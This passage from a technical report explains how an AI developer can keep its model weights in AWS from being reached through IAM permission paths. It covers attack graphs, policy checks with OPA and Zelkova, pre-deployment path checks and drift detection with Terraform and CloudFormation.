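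The choice of test paths can change the result. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* compared five tools, including the developer's own, and found coverage from 7% to 93%. But 25 of the 57 paths came from his tool's catalogue, and on the other 32 a different tool, Prowler, came first. A team should use paths from several sources and include some that a boundary or denial blocks, so that a tool can't score well by reporting everything.

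Storage access logs test the graph against real events. If $L$ is the set of principals that the logs show reading the weights, each one should have been in the reach set at the time:

$$L \setminus R = \varnothing$$

Any principal in $L$ but not in $R$ indicates a gap, which may come from a missing policy, a late update or a tool error. Principals in $R$ but not in $L$ are expected, because most principals that could read the weights never try to.

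The team can use these logs to check only the last step of a path. If an engineer gets to the weights through the export job, the storage log shows the export role, not the engineer. The team can check earlier steps with AWS's record of who assumed each role. A successful sign-in to the deployment role with no matching edge in the graph would reveal the missing Identity Center assignments. Shared keys are harder to check because the log can show that someone used a key but not who. Any such entry for a weight store deserves an investigation.

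As a third comparison, the team can check the graph's direct readers of a bucket against the provider's own access analysis. AWS (2025) added a feature to Access Analyzer that lists every user and role in the organisation with access to a chosen bucket. A principal that appears only on this list suggests that the graph lacks an edge, while one that appears only in the graph may have a permission that another policy blocks.

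The lists won't always match, even if both are correct. AWS supports this analysis for S3 buckets and some database resources, but not for encryption keys or disk backups. The team should therefore compare the lists of who may read the bucket before checking who may also decrypt the files. Access Analyzer also reports only who currently has access, so it can't confirm the indirect part of the reach set. With changes A and B in force, it could check the training role and the export role but not the other 46 principals.

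On Google Cloud, this comparison may be less independent than it seems, because Policy Analyzer and many collectors read the same inventory. If the inventory has missed a policy change, both lists will be wrong in the same way. A collector that reads policies directly from the storage service gives a better test, and a small test costs little because Google allows each organisation 20 free analysis queries a day.

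## Checking individual policies before deployment

An attack graph of the live cloud shows a dangerous permission only after someone has granted it. If the developer declares its permissions in code, the pipeline can test a proposed policy before it takes effect. The simplest tests check each policy on its own. They can catch change A, which lets the export role read the weights, but they can't show why change B, which lets the deployment role replace the export job's code, is dangerous.

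### Where the check runs

Suppose the developer uses Terraform, a common infrastructure-as-code tool. An engineer edits a file to give the export role access to the weights, then opens a pull request so that colleagues can merge the edit into the main copy of the code. Terraform then produces a plan, and the policy-as-code check either blocks the plan or lets Terraform apply it.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a pipeline that runs its checks when someone opens a pull request and again after the merge. Any failure in the first run appears as a comment on the pull request, and the pipeline deploys the change only if the second run passes. The second run is useful because someone else may have edited the same policy in the meantime. Engineers can also run the checks in a code editor, which gives faster feedback, but they can ignore the results there.

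None of this covers an engineer who edits a policy directly in the AWS console, because that change never goes through the pipeline.

### Rules that match patterns

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that tests data against rules in a language called Rego. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* explains how to convert a plan to JSON, a structured text format, so that OPA can read it. For each resource, the plan gives its type, the action Terraform would take and its settings before and after. This rule blocks new readers of the weights bucket:

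```
package weights

approved := {"aws_iam_role_policy.training"}

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_iam_role_policy"
    not r.address in approved
    policy := json.unmarshal(r.change.after.policy)
    some s in policy.Statement
    s.Effect == "Allow"
    s.Action == "s3:GetObject"
    s.Resource == "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*"
    msg := sprintf("%v adds a reader of the weights", [r.address])
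}
```

The rule checks every role policy in the plan except the training role's, because that role already has access. A plan stores each policy as one long string, as shown in a sample plan from Styra, the company that created OPA, so the rule unpacks the string to read the policy's statements. If a statement allows "s3:GetObject" (the action for reading a file) on the weights bucket, the rule adds a message to the list of reasons to deny the plan.

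The rule would catch change A if the engineer wrote this:

```
{"Effect": "Allow",
 "Action": "s3:GetObject",
 "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*"}
```

But it would miss this version:

```
{"Effect": "Allow",
 "Action": ["s3:GetObject"],
 "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*"]}
```

AWS treats the two statements the same way because it accepts either a single value or a list. But the rule compares the action with a string, so it doesn't match when that string is inside a list.

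The team could extend the rule to handle lists, but the rule would then need to handle wildcards such as "s3:Get\*" and statements that allow everything except certain actions. It would also need to cover the bucket's own policy and policies that engineers write separately and attach to a role. A broader rule can also raise false alarms. For example, a rule that blocks "s3:\*" would flag a role's policy that allows every S3 action but denies access to the weights bucket.

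A policy can also pass the check because its text is missing from the plan. If one plan creates both a bucket and a policy that refers to it, Terraform may not know the bucket's identifier until the bucket exists. The plan then marks the policy's text as unknown, and the rule finds nothing to match. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, the hosted version of Terraform treats an empty list of reasons to reject the plan as a pass. The team should add a second rule that blocks any plan in which a policy's text is unknown.

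OPA's tutorial includes a rule that silently matches nothing. The tutorial's policy scores each Terraform plan by the number and type of its changes, and automatically approves plans that score below 30 and don't touch IAM. To find IAM changes, the code checks for resources whose type is exactly "aws_iam". Terraform's IAM resource types have longer names, such as "aws_iam_role", so the code as printed would approve a plan whose only change was to let a new role read the weights.

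Checkov, another open-source tool, has more than 750 ready-made rules for common mistakes in infrastructure code. These rules can't specify which bucket holds the weights, so the developer would still have to write its own rules. Checkov also supports rules about how resources connect, but it finds those connections in the code it scans, not in the live cloud.

AWS suggests keeping custom Checkov rules in one central repository and running them from all the others. The same arrangement would help with the OPA rule above, because engineers couldn't add their own roles to the approved list if only the security team could edit the central repository.

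A team that relies on pattern rules can make them safer by blocking every statement that doesn't match an approved form, rather than only known bad statements. An unfamiliar way of writing a permission would then cause a false alarm instead of letting an identity that can read the weights go undetected.

### Turning a policy into a formula

A more reliable check analyzes what the policy means. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool AWS built for this purpose, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. They call pattern checks "unsound" because these checks don't fully account for the meaning of the policy language. Testing every possible request is impractical because there are far too many.

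Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula about a request, which has a principal $p$, an action $a$ and a resource $r$. The formula is true if the policy allows the request:

$$\text{allows}(p,a,r) = \left(\bigvee_{s \in \text{Allow}} s(p,a,r)\right) \wedge \neg\left(\bigvee_{s \in \text{Deny}} s(p,a,r)\right)$$

The formula requires that at least one "allow" statement matches the request and no "deny" statement does. The two versions of change A above produce the same formula because putting a single item in a list doesn't change its meaning. A wildcard becomes a condition on text, so "s3:Get\*" means that the action's name starts with "s3:Get".

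To compare an old policy with a new one, Zelkova uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there aren't any. Here it searches for a request that satisfies

$$\text{new}(p,a,r) \wedge \neg\,\text{old}(p,a,r)$$

If no such request exists, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't.

Suppose the export role's old policy only lets it write files to a bucket called "releases". Change A adds permission to read files in "model-weights". The solver searches for a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't, and reading any file in "model-weights" is one. If the engineer had only rewritten a single value in the old policy as a list, the solver would have proved that the edit adds no access.

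Backes and colleagues give the example of two policies for a university course's files. One lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The other lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves that the second policy allows everything the first does. It can also find requests that only the second allows, such as a stranger reading the answers, because the denial applies only to students.

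The translation into formulas has to be exact. For example, text that matches the pattern "ab\*bc" must start with "ab" and end with "bc". The text "abc" meets both conditions by using the same "b" twice, but it doesn't match the pattern, so Zelkova adds a condition to exclude it.

Zelkova can also catch conditions that are weaker than they look. In another of the paper's examples, a policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if all the source values in the request match a particular topic. A request with no source value also satisfies this condition, so anyone can send messages to the queue, and Zelkova reports it as open to the world.

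### How well Zelkova performs

Wildcards make comparing AWS policies PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, most policies are simple. Zelkova finished 99% of one million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read and translate the policies.

Zelkova runs three solvers at once and uses the first answer. Z3, a solver from Microsoft, was the fastest in about 96% of two million further checks. AWS's own extension of Z3 was the fastest in only 525, but the other two solvers would often never have finished those checks. If all three run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, it returns "unknown".

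These are AWS's figures from 2018, when it was already running Zelkova millions of times a day. They measure speed, not accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the formulas match how AWS interprets policies, and the paper doesn't report a test of that.

Other companies can use the same approach. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that the software company Stedi built on Z3. Stedi wanted to prove that its employees could never access customers' data. An AI developer would want to prove something similar about its weights.

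### AWS's three checks

AWS offers Zelkova's comparisons to customers as "custom policy checks" and charges a fee for each. It released the first two, which check for new access and for named access, in November 2023. In June 2024 it added a check for public access and extended the named-access check from actions to specific resources.

| Check | Input | Meaning of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| New access | An existing policy and a new one | The new policy might allow something that the existing one doesn't |
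| Named access | One policy and a list of actions, resources or both | The policy might allow some of the listed access |
| Public access | One resource policy and the type of resource | The policy might allow public access |

All three checks return a pass or a fail, and a fail also identifies a statement that caused it. If several statements are at fault, the check reports only one, so the engineer has to fix it and run the check again. A role's trust policy counts as a resource policy, according to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, so the team can also check who would be able to assume the training role.

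When a check can't determine whether a policy grants the access in question, it fails the policy. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* says this gives a high degree of assurance that a policy that passes doesn't grant that access.

The new-access check doesn't have to use the previous version of the same policy. AWS also publishes sample *reference policies*, which allow everything except the access a team wants to prevent. Suppose the reference policy allows every request except reading the weights. The solver then looks for a request that satisfies

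$$\text{new}(p,a,r) \wedge \text{reads the weights}(a,r)$$

This gives the same result as a named-access check for that action and bucket. But a reference policy can also restrict who gets access or under what conditions. For the bucket's own policy, the team could write a reference policy that lets only the training role read files. Any edit that added another reader would fail the check.

Reference policies can also cause false alarms. If a reference policy denies every S3 action on the weights bucket, a role that can only list the names of the account's buckets will fail the check. The check treats the permission to list buckets as covering the weights bucket, even though listing doesn't involve any particular bucket. The reference policy should therefore name the specific actions that matter.

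The named-access check accepts up to 100 actions and 100 resources, according to AWS's *Access*. AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* explains that when the team lists both, a policy fails if it allows at least one of the actions on at least one of the resources. A single check therefore can't flag only the policies that grant two permissions together. The backup role in the earlier example would fail a check for reading the bucket even though it can't decrypt the weights. The team still needs that warning, and it should run a similar check on the key's policy whenever someone edits it.

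AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* lists 26 resource types that the public-access check covers, including buckets, encryption keys, backup vaults and role trust policies. Disk snapshots aren't on the list, so a team that stores weights on disks would need another way to check whether anyone had shared a snapshot.

A bucket policy could pass the check for public access and still let one outside company's account read the weights, because AWS broadly defines public access as access by anyone outside a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users that the policy itself names. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that AWS also counts a policy as public if it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses.

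All three checks use only the policies in the request, so they can't determine, for instance, whether an account belongs to the developer's organisation. If a bucket's policy allows the whole organisation to read and an engineer narrows it to one account inside the organisation, the new-access check can't confirm that this reduces access.

### Changes A and B

Suppose the export job is a Lambda function. Change A edits the export role's policy to let the role read the weights bucket and use the bucket's key. Change B edits the deployment role's policy to let that role replace the function's code. The pipeline runs each check on the changed role's policy before deployment.

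| Check | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule against new readers | Blocks it, if the policy has the expected form | Passes |
| New access, compared with the old policy | Fails | Fails |
| Named access, for reading the weights | Fails | Passes |
| Public access | Doesn't apply to a role's own policy | Doesn't apply to a role's own policy |
| Reach set if the other change is already in force | Rises from 6 to 48 | Rises from 7 to 48 |

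Change A fails both checks that apply to it, and the named-access check shows that the new permission concerns the weights. But the results don't include the deployment role or the 40 engineers, who also gain a path to the weights if change B is already in force.

Change B passes the named-access check because the deployment role's policy doesn't let it read the bucket. But the team has checked for the wrong thing, because if change A is already in force, anyone who can replace the job's code can get the weights.

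The new-access check does flag change B, but it would also flag permission to restart a test server. In a company that grants new permissions every day, reviewers would see these flags constantly. The check reports which statement adds access, but not whether that access leads to the weights.

The team could add code replacement to the named-access list. If it listed the action without specifying functions, the deployment role would always fail the check, because its purpose is to replace code. It would be better to list the functions whose roles can read the weights. If change A were already in force, the list would include the export job, and change B would fail. If change B came first, the export job wouldn't be on the list yet, and change B would pass. When change A arrived, the team would then have to add the job to the list and re-check every policy already in force.

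One of AWS's sample reference policies lists actions that can help someone gain more permissions, but AWS says the list isn't complete. Even a complete list wouldn't be enough, because the resources that matter change whenever the graph does.

### Why separate results can't simply be combined

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pipeline can't check each policy separately and then combine the results, even for one request. In the paper's example, a role in one account tries to read a bucket in another. The table applies this example to the evaluation role trying to read the main weights bucket, which is in a different account.

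| Who the bucket's policy allows | Does the bucket's policy allow the role by name? | Does the role's policy allow the read? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluation account | No | No | Denied |
| Nobody | No | Yes | Denied |
| The evaluation account | No | Yes | Allowed |

The second and third rows have the same two answers but different outcomes, so no rule that uses only those answers can predict both outcomes. In the third row, the bucket's policy grants access to the account as a whole, and the account can pass that access on to its roles. When Zelkova analyzes only the bucket's policy, it finds no permission for the evaluation role.

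AWS has built an internal tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that handles this by checking the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for its account. If no policy denies the request, the tool allows it when

$$\text{role's policy allows} \wedge (\text{bucket allows role} \vee \text{bucket allows account})$$

Barnett and colleagues compared the tool with AWS's real authorization system on about 1,500 test cases, and the two agreed every time. The cases covered combinations of policy types and outcomes, but not the many ways to write each policy, which the tool relies on Zelkova to handle. The tests also uncovered two unusual cases that AWS's documentation didn't describe correctly, and AWS has since changed it.

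The tool answered 99% of one million requests within 349 milliseconds. Amazon uses it to find every principal with access to certain sensitive data, and to test changes to organisation-wide limits before applying them. In 2025 the researchers said they were building versions for customers. The three custom policy checks still don't combine a role's policy with a bucket's policy.

Even this tool wouldn't detect the path that changes A and B create, because it checks whether AWS would allow a single request, and the path needs at least two. Connecting those requests requires the job's settings, which show that the job runs as the export role. A tool that reads only policies doesn't have that information.

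## Checking whether a planned change opens a path to the weights

The live attack graph already shows which role the export job runs as and what that role can read, so a path check can add the planned change to a copy of the graph and recompute the reach set before anyone deploys the change. The result shows who would gain a path to the weights.

### Building the predicted graph

The check starts with the Terraform plan, which has an entry for every resource in the configuration, including those Terraform won't change, according to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*. The checker skips entries marked "no-op" and keeps creations, updates and deletions. A replacement appears as a creation and a deletion together. If the creation comes first, the old and new resources both exist for a while, so the check should include both.

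The checker then turns each entry into policies to add and remove. For an update, it removes the "before" version and adds the "after" version. Deleting a policy can also open a path. Suppose a support role has permission to read every bucket and use every key, but the weights bucket's own policy denies that role access. A plan that deletes the bucket's policy grants no new permissions, but it adds the support role to the reach set.

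A Terraform plan also identifies a role by its address in the code, such as "aws_iam_role.export", while the graph uses the identifier that AWS assigned. For an existing role, the checker can find that identifier in the plan's "before" values. A new role doesn't have one yet, so the checker gives it a temporary node.

The checker applies these changes to a copy of the graph and the policies behind it, because the edges alone don't show what a boundary or denial was blocking. The copy can store only its differences from the live graph, which avoids duplicating millions of edges. The checker then re-evaluates the affected edges and searches backwards from the weights. By the earlier estimates, this takes milliseconds for an edit to one role, but up to 13 minutes for an organisation-wide limit.

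A plan may also create a new weight store, such as a replica of the weights bucket. The checker should add the replica to its list of targets, or it will miss everyone who can read only the replica.

### The rule

Let $R(G)$ be the reach set of the live graph $G$, let $G + C$ be the predicted graph after a change $C$, and let $V$ be the list of principals that the team has approved to reach the weights. The unapproved principals that the change adds are

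$$U(C) = \big(R(G + C) \setminus R(G)\big) \setminus V$$

The check blocks the change if $U(C)$ contains any principals. In the running example, suppose the approved list includes the original six principals and the export role, which needs the weights to do its job.

| Change under test | Already in force | Principals added | Unapproved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither | 1 | 0 | Pass |
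| B | Neither | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| B | A | 41 | 41 | Block |
| A | B | 42 | 41 | Block |

Checking policies one at a time couldn't distinguish the second row from the third. When the path check blocks a change, it should print the path, so that the engineer who proposed change B, for example, can see that the export job leads to the weights.

The rule covers only gains, because otherwise one old unapproved path would block every later change. As a result, it can miss a second path for a principal that already has one. Suppose A and B are both in force by mistake, and the team plans to withdraw B next week. Before then, somebody proposes letting the 40 engineers assume the training role. The reach set stays at 48, so the change passes, and the engineers keep their access after the team withdraws B. A stricter check would also report any new edge that leads into the reach set, even if the set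 doesn't grow, but reviewers would have more to read.

### Why code alone is a poor base

It would be simpler to build the graph from the code alone, without the live cloud. PyPI's *tfprivesc* documents a free scanner that takes this approach, searching a Terraform plan for chains of permissions that lead to administrator access. It needs no credentials for the AWS account, so an intruder who took over the scanner would gain no access to AWS.

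The scanner checks only the resources that Terraform manages in that plan. If the export job is defined in another team's code, the plan for change B contains permission to replace a function's code but no function to use it on. The scanner labels this permission "latent" and lets the change through. It also doesn't account for permissions boundaries or organisation-wide limits, and it doesn't treat a weights bucket as a target.

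Even combining the code from every repository would miss resources that people made by hand. Suppose a change lets every role whose name starts with "export-" read the weights and use the key. The code declares one such role, but last year an engineer made another, "export-test", in the AWS console, and 15 contractors can assume it. A check based on code predicts a reach set of 7, while the live graph gives 23 because it also includes the second role and the contractors.

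SpecterOps points out that the policies determining whether AWS allows a single request are in different places and usually belong to different teams. The live graph combines these policies, so it is a better base for checking a planned change, despite the delays and gaps described earlier.

### Values that don't exist until deployment

The live graph can't supply values that AWS will create during the deployment. As the OPA example showed, one missing identifier can leave a whole policy unknown. HashiCorp warns that the plan's summary of the expected outcome omits unknown values or sets them to null, so they look the same as values that nobody set. A checker that read only this summary would mistake an unknown policy for no policy. It should also read the "after_unknown" field, which marks each unknown value.

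Terraform may also postpone looking up outside data until it applies the plan. If a plan's "complete" field is false, at least one more round of planning and applying is expected. If such a plan passes the check, the result covers only the first round.

Unknown values are more common in careful code. According to PyPI, an engineer who limits a policy to a new bucket must reference that bucket's identifier, which makes the policy text unknown. A policy that covers every resource uses a plain "\*", which the scanner can read. The scanner therefore often misses careful policies, so a result of "no findings" is weaker evidence than it looks.

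Suppose a plan creates a reports bucket and a role to read it, and 12 analysts can assume the role. The role's policy refers to the new bucket, so the policy's text is unknown. The reach set stays at 6 if the policy covers only the reports bucket, but grows to 19 (the original 6, the new role and the 12 analysts) if it also covers the weights.

| Treatment of the unknown policy | If it covers only reports | If it also covers the weights |
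|---|---|---|
| Assume it grants nothing | Passes | Passes, and misses 13 principals |
| Assume it grants everything | Blocks a harmless change | Blocks |
| Ask a person to read the code | Passes after a delay | Blocks, if the reader notices |
| Create the bucket first, then plan again | Passes after two deployments | Blocks the second deployment |

It is unsafe for weights to assume that unknown policies grant nothing, but assuming that they grant everything would block many ordinary releases, most often those whose authors had limited their policies properly. With a permissions boundary on new roles, the stricter assumption would block fewer releases. If the boundary doesn't allow reading the weights or taking control of other roles, the checker can rule out most of the paths that the unknown policies might open.

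The plan also lists the objects that an expression refers to, but this list fills only part of the gap. It can show which new bucket a missing identifier belongs to, but it leaves out names written as ordinary text. A policy whose only listed reference is the reports bucket could still contain the weights bucket's name, so the checker has to read the source code to recover what the list omits.

A sensible design runs the check twice, first assuming that unknown policies grant everything and then assuming that they grant nothing. If the change passes the first run, it can go ahead. If it fails the second, the check blocks it. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and a person looks at the code or the team splits the deployment. ProVerB's *CloudFORMAL* describes an earlier tool for AWS templates that also reports each security property as true, false or unknown.

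### When two changes pass separately

A prediction that is correct when it is made can be wrong by the time the change is deployed. Suppose the live reach set has 6 members and two teams are working on the same morning.

| Time | Event | Predicted reach set | True reach set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Change A passes, because the team has approved the export role | 7 | 6 |
| 10:05 | Change B passes, because it adds nobody | 6 | 6 |
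| 10:20 | Change A goes live | | 7 |
| 10:21 | Change B goes live | | 48 |

Both checks were correct for the graph they used, but that graph contained neither change. Together, the changes let 42 more principals reach the weights. The export role is approved, but the other 41 are not. Terraform has a lock that stops two people from changing the same set of resources at once, but it doesn't help if the two teams keep their resources in separate sets.

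The surest fix is to deploy changes one at a time, with each waiting until the previous one is live and in the graph. The check would then test change B against a graph that includes change A, and would block B. But if a deployment takes 5 minutes and the graph takes 3 more to catch up, the queue can handle only 180 changes a day. The team can let changes that don't affect permissions skip the queue, but not changes that merely leave the reach set unchanged, because change B does that when checked without A.

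Rechecking just before deployment is faster, because no change has to wait for another. In the example, the pipeline would test B again at 10:21. But change A went live only a minute earlier, and CloudTrail's files take a few minutes to arrive, so the graph might still lack A. If it did, B would pass again. Such overlaps aren't rare in a cloud with 1,000 permission changes a day, where three or four happen every five minutes on average.

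The pipeline can close that gap by recording each change in the graph as soon as it passes the recheck, before deployment begins. At 10:20 the pipeline records A, so at 10:21 it blocks B. If A's deployment then fails, the pipeline has to delete A's record from the graph. The exception is a change that removes access, which the pipeline should record only after it has taken effect. Only the recheck and the recording have to happen one change at a time, and deployments can overlap. If those two steps together take a second per change, the pipeline can easily keep up with 1,000 changes a day.

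The same idea can warn engineers earlier. At code review, the checker can add every approved change that is still waiting for deployment, except those that remove access, since they may hide a path. Ten waiting changes could go live in 1,024 combinations, but the checker only has to test all ten together. New permissions can only enlarge the reach set, so if all the changes together add no unapproved principals, no smaller combination does. However, a waiting change that nobody ever deploys can block other people's work.

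A check after deployment catches whatever the other checks miss, including changes made outside the code. But by then the path is open, and revoking a permission does not take effect immediately.

| Method | What happens to change B at 10:21 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serial deployment | Blocked | About 180 changes a day |
| Recheck just before deployment | Blocked only if the graph already contains A | A gap of several minutes |
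| Recheck and record together | Blocked | Cleaning up after failed deployments |
| Check after deployment | Goes live, then the team withdraws it | A path that is open for minutes or longer |

### Where to enforce the result

A check at code review can't stop someone who deploys without a review, and an approved change may wait days for deployment while the graph keeps changing.

The deployment service is a stronger place for the check if it's the only identity that can change permissions. It should apply the saved plan file that the checker tested, because a new plan made after approval could contain different changes.

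This arrangement makes the deployment service very powerful. If it can edit the weights bucket's policy, it belongs in the reach set, along with everyone who can alter its code or settings. A developer can limit that power by giving the service fewer permissions. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026) describes a free tool that writes a baseline policy for deploying the resources in a plan. The team should generate the policy from the plan for an ordinary release, since a plan that edits roles would produce a policy that allows such edits. A separate service, controlled by fewer people, could then handle changes to permissions.

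Organisation-wide limits work even if somebody skips the check. A limit could deny access to the weights bucket to everyone except the training role and the export role. If an engineer then used the AWS console to give another role access, AWS would still refuse that role's requests. But this limit wouldn't stop the path from A and B, because the engineers reach the weights through the export role, which the limit allows. To stop that path, the team would need a second limit that lets only a small release team replace the export job's code. The path check can show which limits are worth writing. AWS doesn't apply service control policies to principals in the organisation's management account, so the developer should keep ordinary users and workloads out of that account.

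### Emergency exceptions

Suppose change A is in force and the export job fails at 02:00. The engineer on call needs to replace the job's code. The quickest fix is change B, but the check blocks it because it would add 41 unapproved principals. An exception for that engineer alone adds one principal, which raises the reach set from 7 to 8. The team should record who approved the exception, which path it allows and when it ends.

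Two things then have to expire, the engineer's place on the approved list and the permission itself. If only the approval expires, the blocking rule won't notice, because the engineer is already in $R(G)$ and no later change adds them. The pipeline therefore needs a second rule for the live graph. With $V(t)$ as the approved list at time $t$, it should raise an alert whenever

$$R(G) \setminus V(t) \neq \varnothing$$

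An AWS policy can include an end time as a condition, so that a permission expires without anyone having to remove it. An evaluator that treats every condition as unknown, as AWSHound does, would keep showing the path after the permission expires. The team should make its evaluator compare dates, which it can do offline.

Exceptions can also become too broad. With tfprivesc, a team can accept existing findings by listing them in a baseline file, or suppress one with a comment in the code. The example comment on PyPI includes a review date, but the exception doesn't expire on that date. The scanner matches baseline entries by rule and resource address, so if somebody later loosened the same policy, the old entry could still cover it. For weights, it is safer to tie each exception to a principal and a complete path, so that any other path needs its own approval.

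### When the check itself fails

The checker may crash, run out of time or find that the graph is hours old. The pipeline then has to block the change or allow it without a check. In a cloud with 1,000 changes a day, an hour's failure affects about 42 changes. Blocking delays all of them, perhaps including an urgent repair. If the pipeline allows them, any of them could open a path to the weights, and someone who wanted to get a change through would have a reason to break the checker.

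For weights, blocking changes while the graph is unavailable is the better default, but only if teams will tolerate it. PyPI warns that when a new scanner fails every build, teams usually set their pipeline to continue despite errors, "after which the tool stops mattering". A change that only removes permissions or adds denials can't enlarge the reach set, so it can safely go ahead without the graph. This lets the team cut off an intruder even while the checker is down. Other urgent changes can use the exception process, with a second person's approval and a check as soon as the graph is available again.

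### Tools that check paths

The closest published match to this design is a pair of tools for Google Cloud. Geesaman's talk *Pipeline Precognition* (2024) describes Caizen, which keeps a graph of a live environment almost up to date and calculates the attack paths in it. The second tool, Psychiac, runs in the deployment pipeline, captures the proposed changes and uses Caizen's graph to find the attack paths they would introduce. The description of the talk gives no error rates.

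*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) uses a different method, in which a program called a model checker explores the states a system can get into. The model checker represents an AWS organisation as a set of true-or-false values and each AWS action as a rule for changing them. It looks for one-step attacks first, then two-step attacks, and so on. If the user leaves the attacker's starting identity blank, it can find every principal that can reach the target, which amounts to a reach set. It works from a file, which a team can edit to test a change without making it in AWS.

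This method can follow attacks that change policies along the way. In one example, a role can't edit its own permissions but can create other roles, and it could use one of them to remove the policy that protects a bucket. An attack graph needs a separate kind of edge for each such technique.

A security team at a large financial institution tried the program on about 100 pre-production accounts. It made 141 requests, of which 99 returned at least one path and 42 returned none within 10 steps. Shevrin and Margalit classified every path as correct and say they tested each one in a separate AWS environment. They estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. Many of the others involved principals that were supposed to have access, and a list of approved principals would have filtered them out.

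One finding came from a policy that somebody had apparently copied from another account. The policy denied certain actions to a role but still contained the old account's number, so it had no effect on the role of the same name in the new account. A reviewer could easily have thought that it restricted the new role.

These results are encouraging but don't give a miss rate. The researchers say that the 42 targets without a path were unreachable, but warn that "no results" isn't proof because the program stops searching at a set depth. The requests also covered whole accounts, not individual changes before deployment. Speed could be a problem too. On a laptop, the program took 26 seconds to find a planted two-step path across 5 accounts and six and a half minutes across 80. Timing ended when the program found the expected path, so a full list of principals would take longer.

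The evidence for other tools is thinner:

- PyPI says that people have judged every one of tfprivesc's findings on a set of ordinary Terraform code, but it doesn't state the resulting error rate. A script wrote the plans for the tool's own tests, so they may differ from real Terraform plans.
- Hu and Khurshid suggest running TAC whenever someone commits a change, but they tested it only on finished configurations.
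- *CloudLens* (2024) also finds multi-step attacks in existing configurations.
- *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* presents a tool that AWS uses to scan connected resources in its own services before launch. It therefore examines resources that already exist, not plans.
- Harness' *IaCM Blast Radius Agent* scores the risk of a Terraform plan and draws a graph of how resources depend on each other. Such a graph can show what a change might break, which is different from who could gain access.

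No published study seems to have measured how often a check of planned changes against a live graph misses a path or reports a false one. A developer could measure part of this by having its pipeline collect the new policies after each deployment and compare the resulting graph with the predicted one, edge by edge. If the predicted graph missed no edges in 1,000 typical deployments, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 0.3%, by the formula used earlier for TAC. The comparison has to allow for other changes that went live at the same time. Like a full rebuild, it can't reveal an error in the evaluator itself.

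## Finding drift and new paths in the live environment

A check before deployment can't stop someone who edits a permission in the AWS console, so the pipeline also has to keep examining the live environment. It must compare the live configuration with the code to find drift, and compare the live reach set with the list of principals approved to reach the weights.

Either result can change without the other. Suppose again that the approved list has seven members, the original six and the export role.

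| What happens | Drift | Unapproved principals |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer gives the export job more memory in the console | Yes | 0 |
| Changes A and B both go live through the code | No | 41 |
| A is live through the code, and an engineer makes change B in the console | Yes | 41 |
| A and B are live through the code, and an engineer withdraws B in the console | Yes | 0 |

A drift report would miss the second row, because the cloud matches the code exactly. In the last row, the live environment is safe but the code is dangerous, so redeploying the code to remove the drift would expand the reach set from 7 to 48.

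### How Terraform detects drift

Terraform records the resources it manages and their settings in a state file. To find drift, it requests each resource's current settings from the provider and compares them with that file. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that the cloud has no central list of everything in it, so a program needs a record that a resource exists before it can request its settings. Terraform therefore checks only the resources in its state file.

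HCP Terraform, the hosted version, can run this comparison regularly without changing anything. According to HashiCorp's *Continuous validation*, the comparison doesn't detect new resources created outside Terraform, such as hand-made IAM users. Terraform would therefore report no drift for the hand-made "export-test" role in the earlier example, even though the role and 15 contractors could reach the weights. HashiCorp also says the comparison runs only if the workspace's last run succeeded, so a failed deployment can stop the drift checks.

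Terraform can even miss new permissions on a role it does manage. A forum question, *Confusion about "aws_iam_role.managed_policy_arns" attribute*, quotes the documentation as saying that Terraform ignores policy attachments to a role if the code doesn't set `managed_policy_arns`. In that case, Terraform wouldn't report a policy that someone attached to the export role by hand.

A developer can close this gap for the roles near its weights with what HashiCorp calls "exclusive" resources, which read all of a role's policies and remove any that the code doesn't list. Pulumi, which makes a similar tool, has an equivalent but warns that it reliably detects drift only when the user runs the tool with a refresh option. These resources need a role to attach to, so they don't help with roles missing from the code.

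### What CloudFormation leaves out

CloudFormation is AWS's infrastructure-as-code service. Each template declares a group of resources, called a stack. To detect drift, CloudFormation compares the template's values with the live ones. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* lists the exceptions to this comparison, several of which matter for weight storage.

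| What CloudFormation doesn't reliably check | What a developer could miss |
|---|---|
| Settings that the template leaves at their default | A protection that someone turned off by hand |
| Stacks nested inside the one under test | Any drift in them, unless the team tests each separately |
| Which encryption key a resource uses | A move to a key that more people can use |
| Policies that another stack attaches to a role | A new permission on the role |
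| A Lambda function's source code | New code in the export job |

The last row means an engineer could use change B to replace the export job's code with a program that copies the weights, and CloudFormation would report no drift. The team should also compare the running code's checksum with that of the last approved release.

CloudFormation also labels a stack "IN_SYNC" if none of its resources support drift detection, so the label can mean that CloudFormation checked nothing. The pipeline should record how many resources CloudFormation compared.

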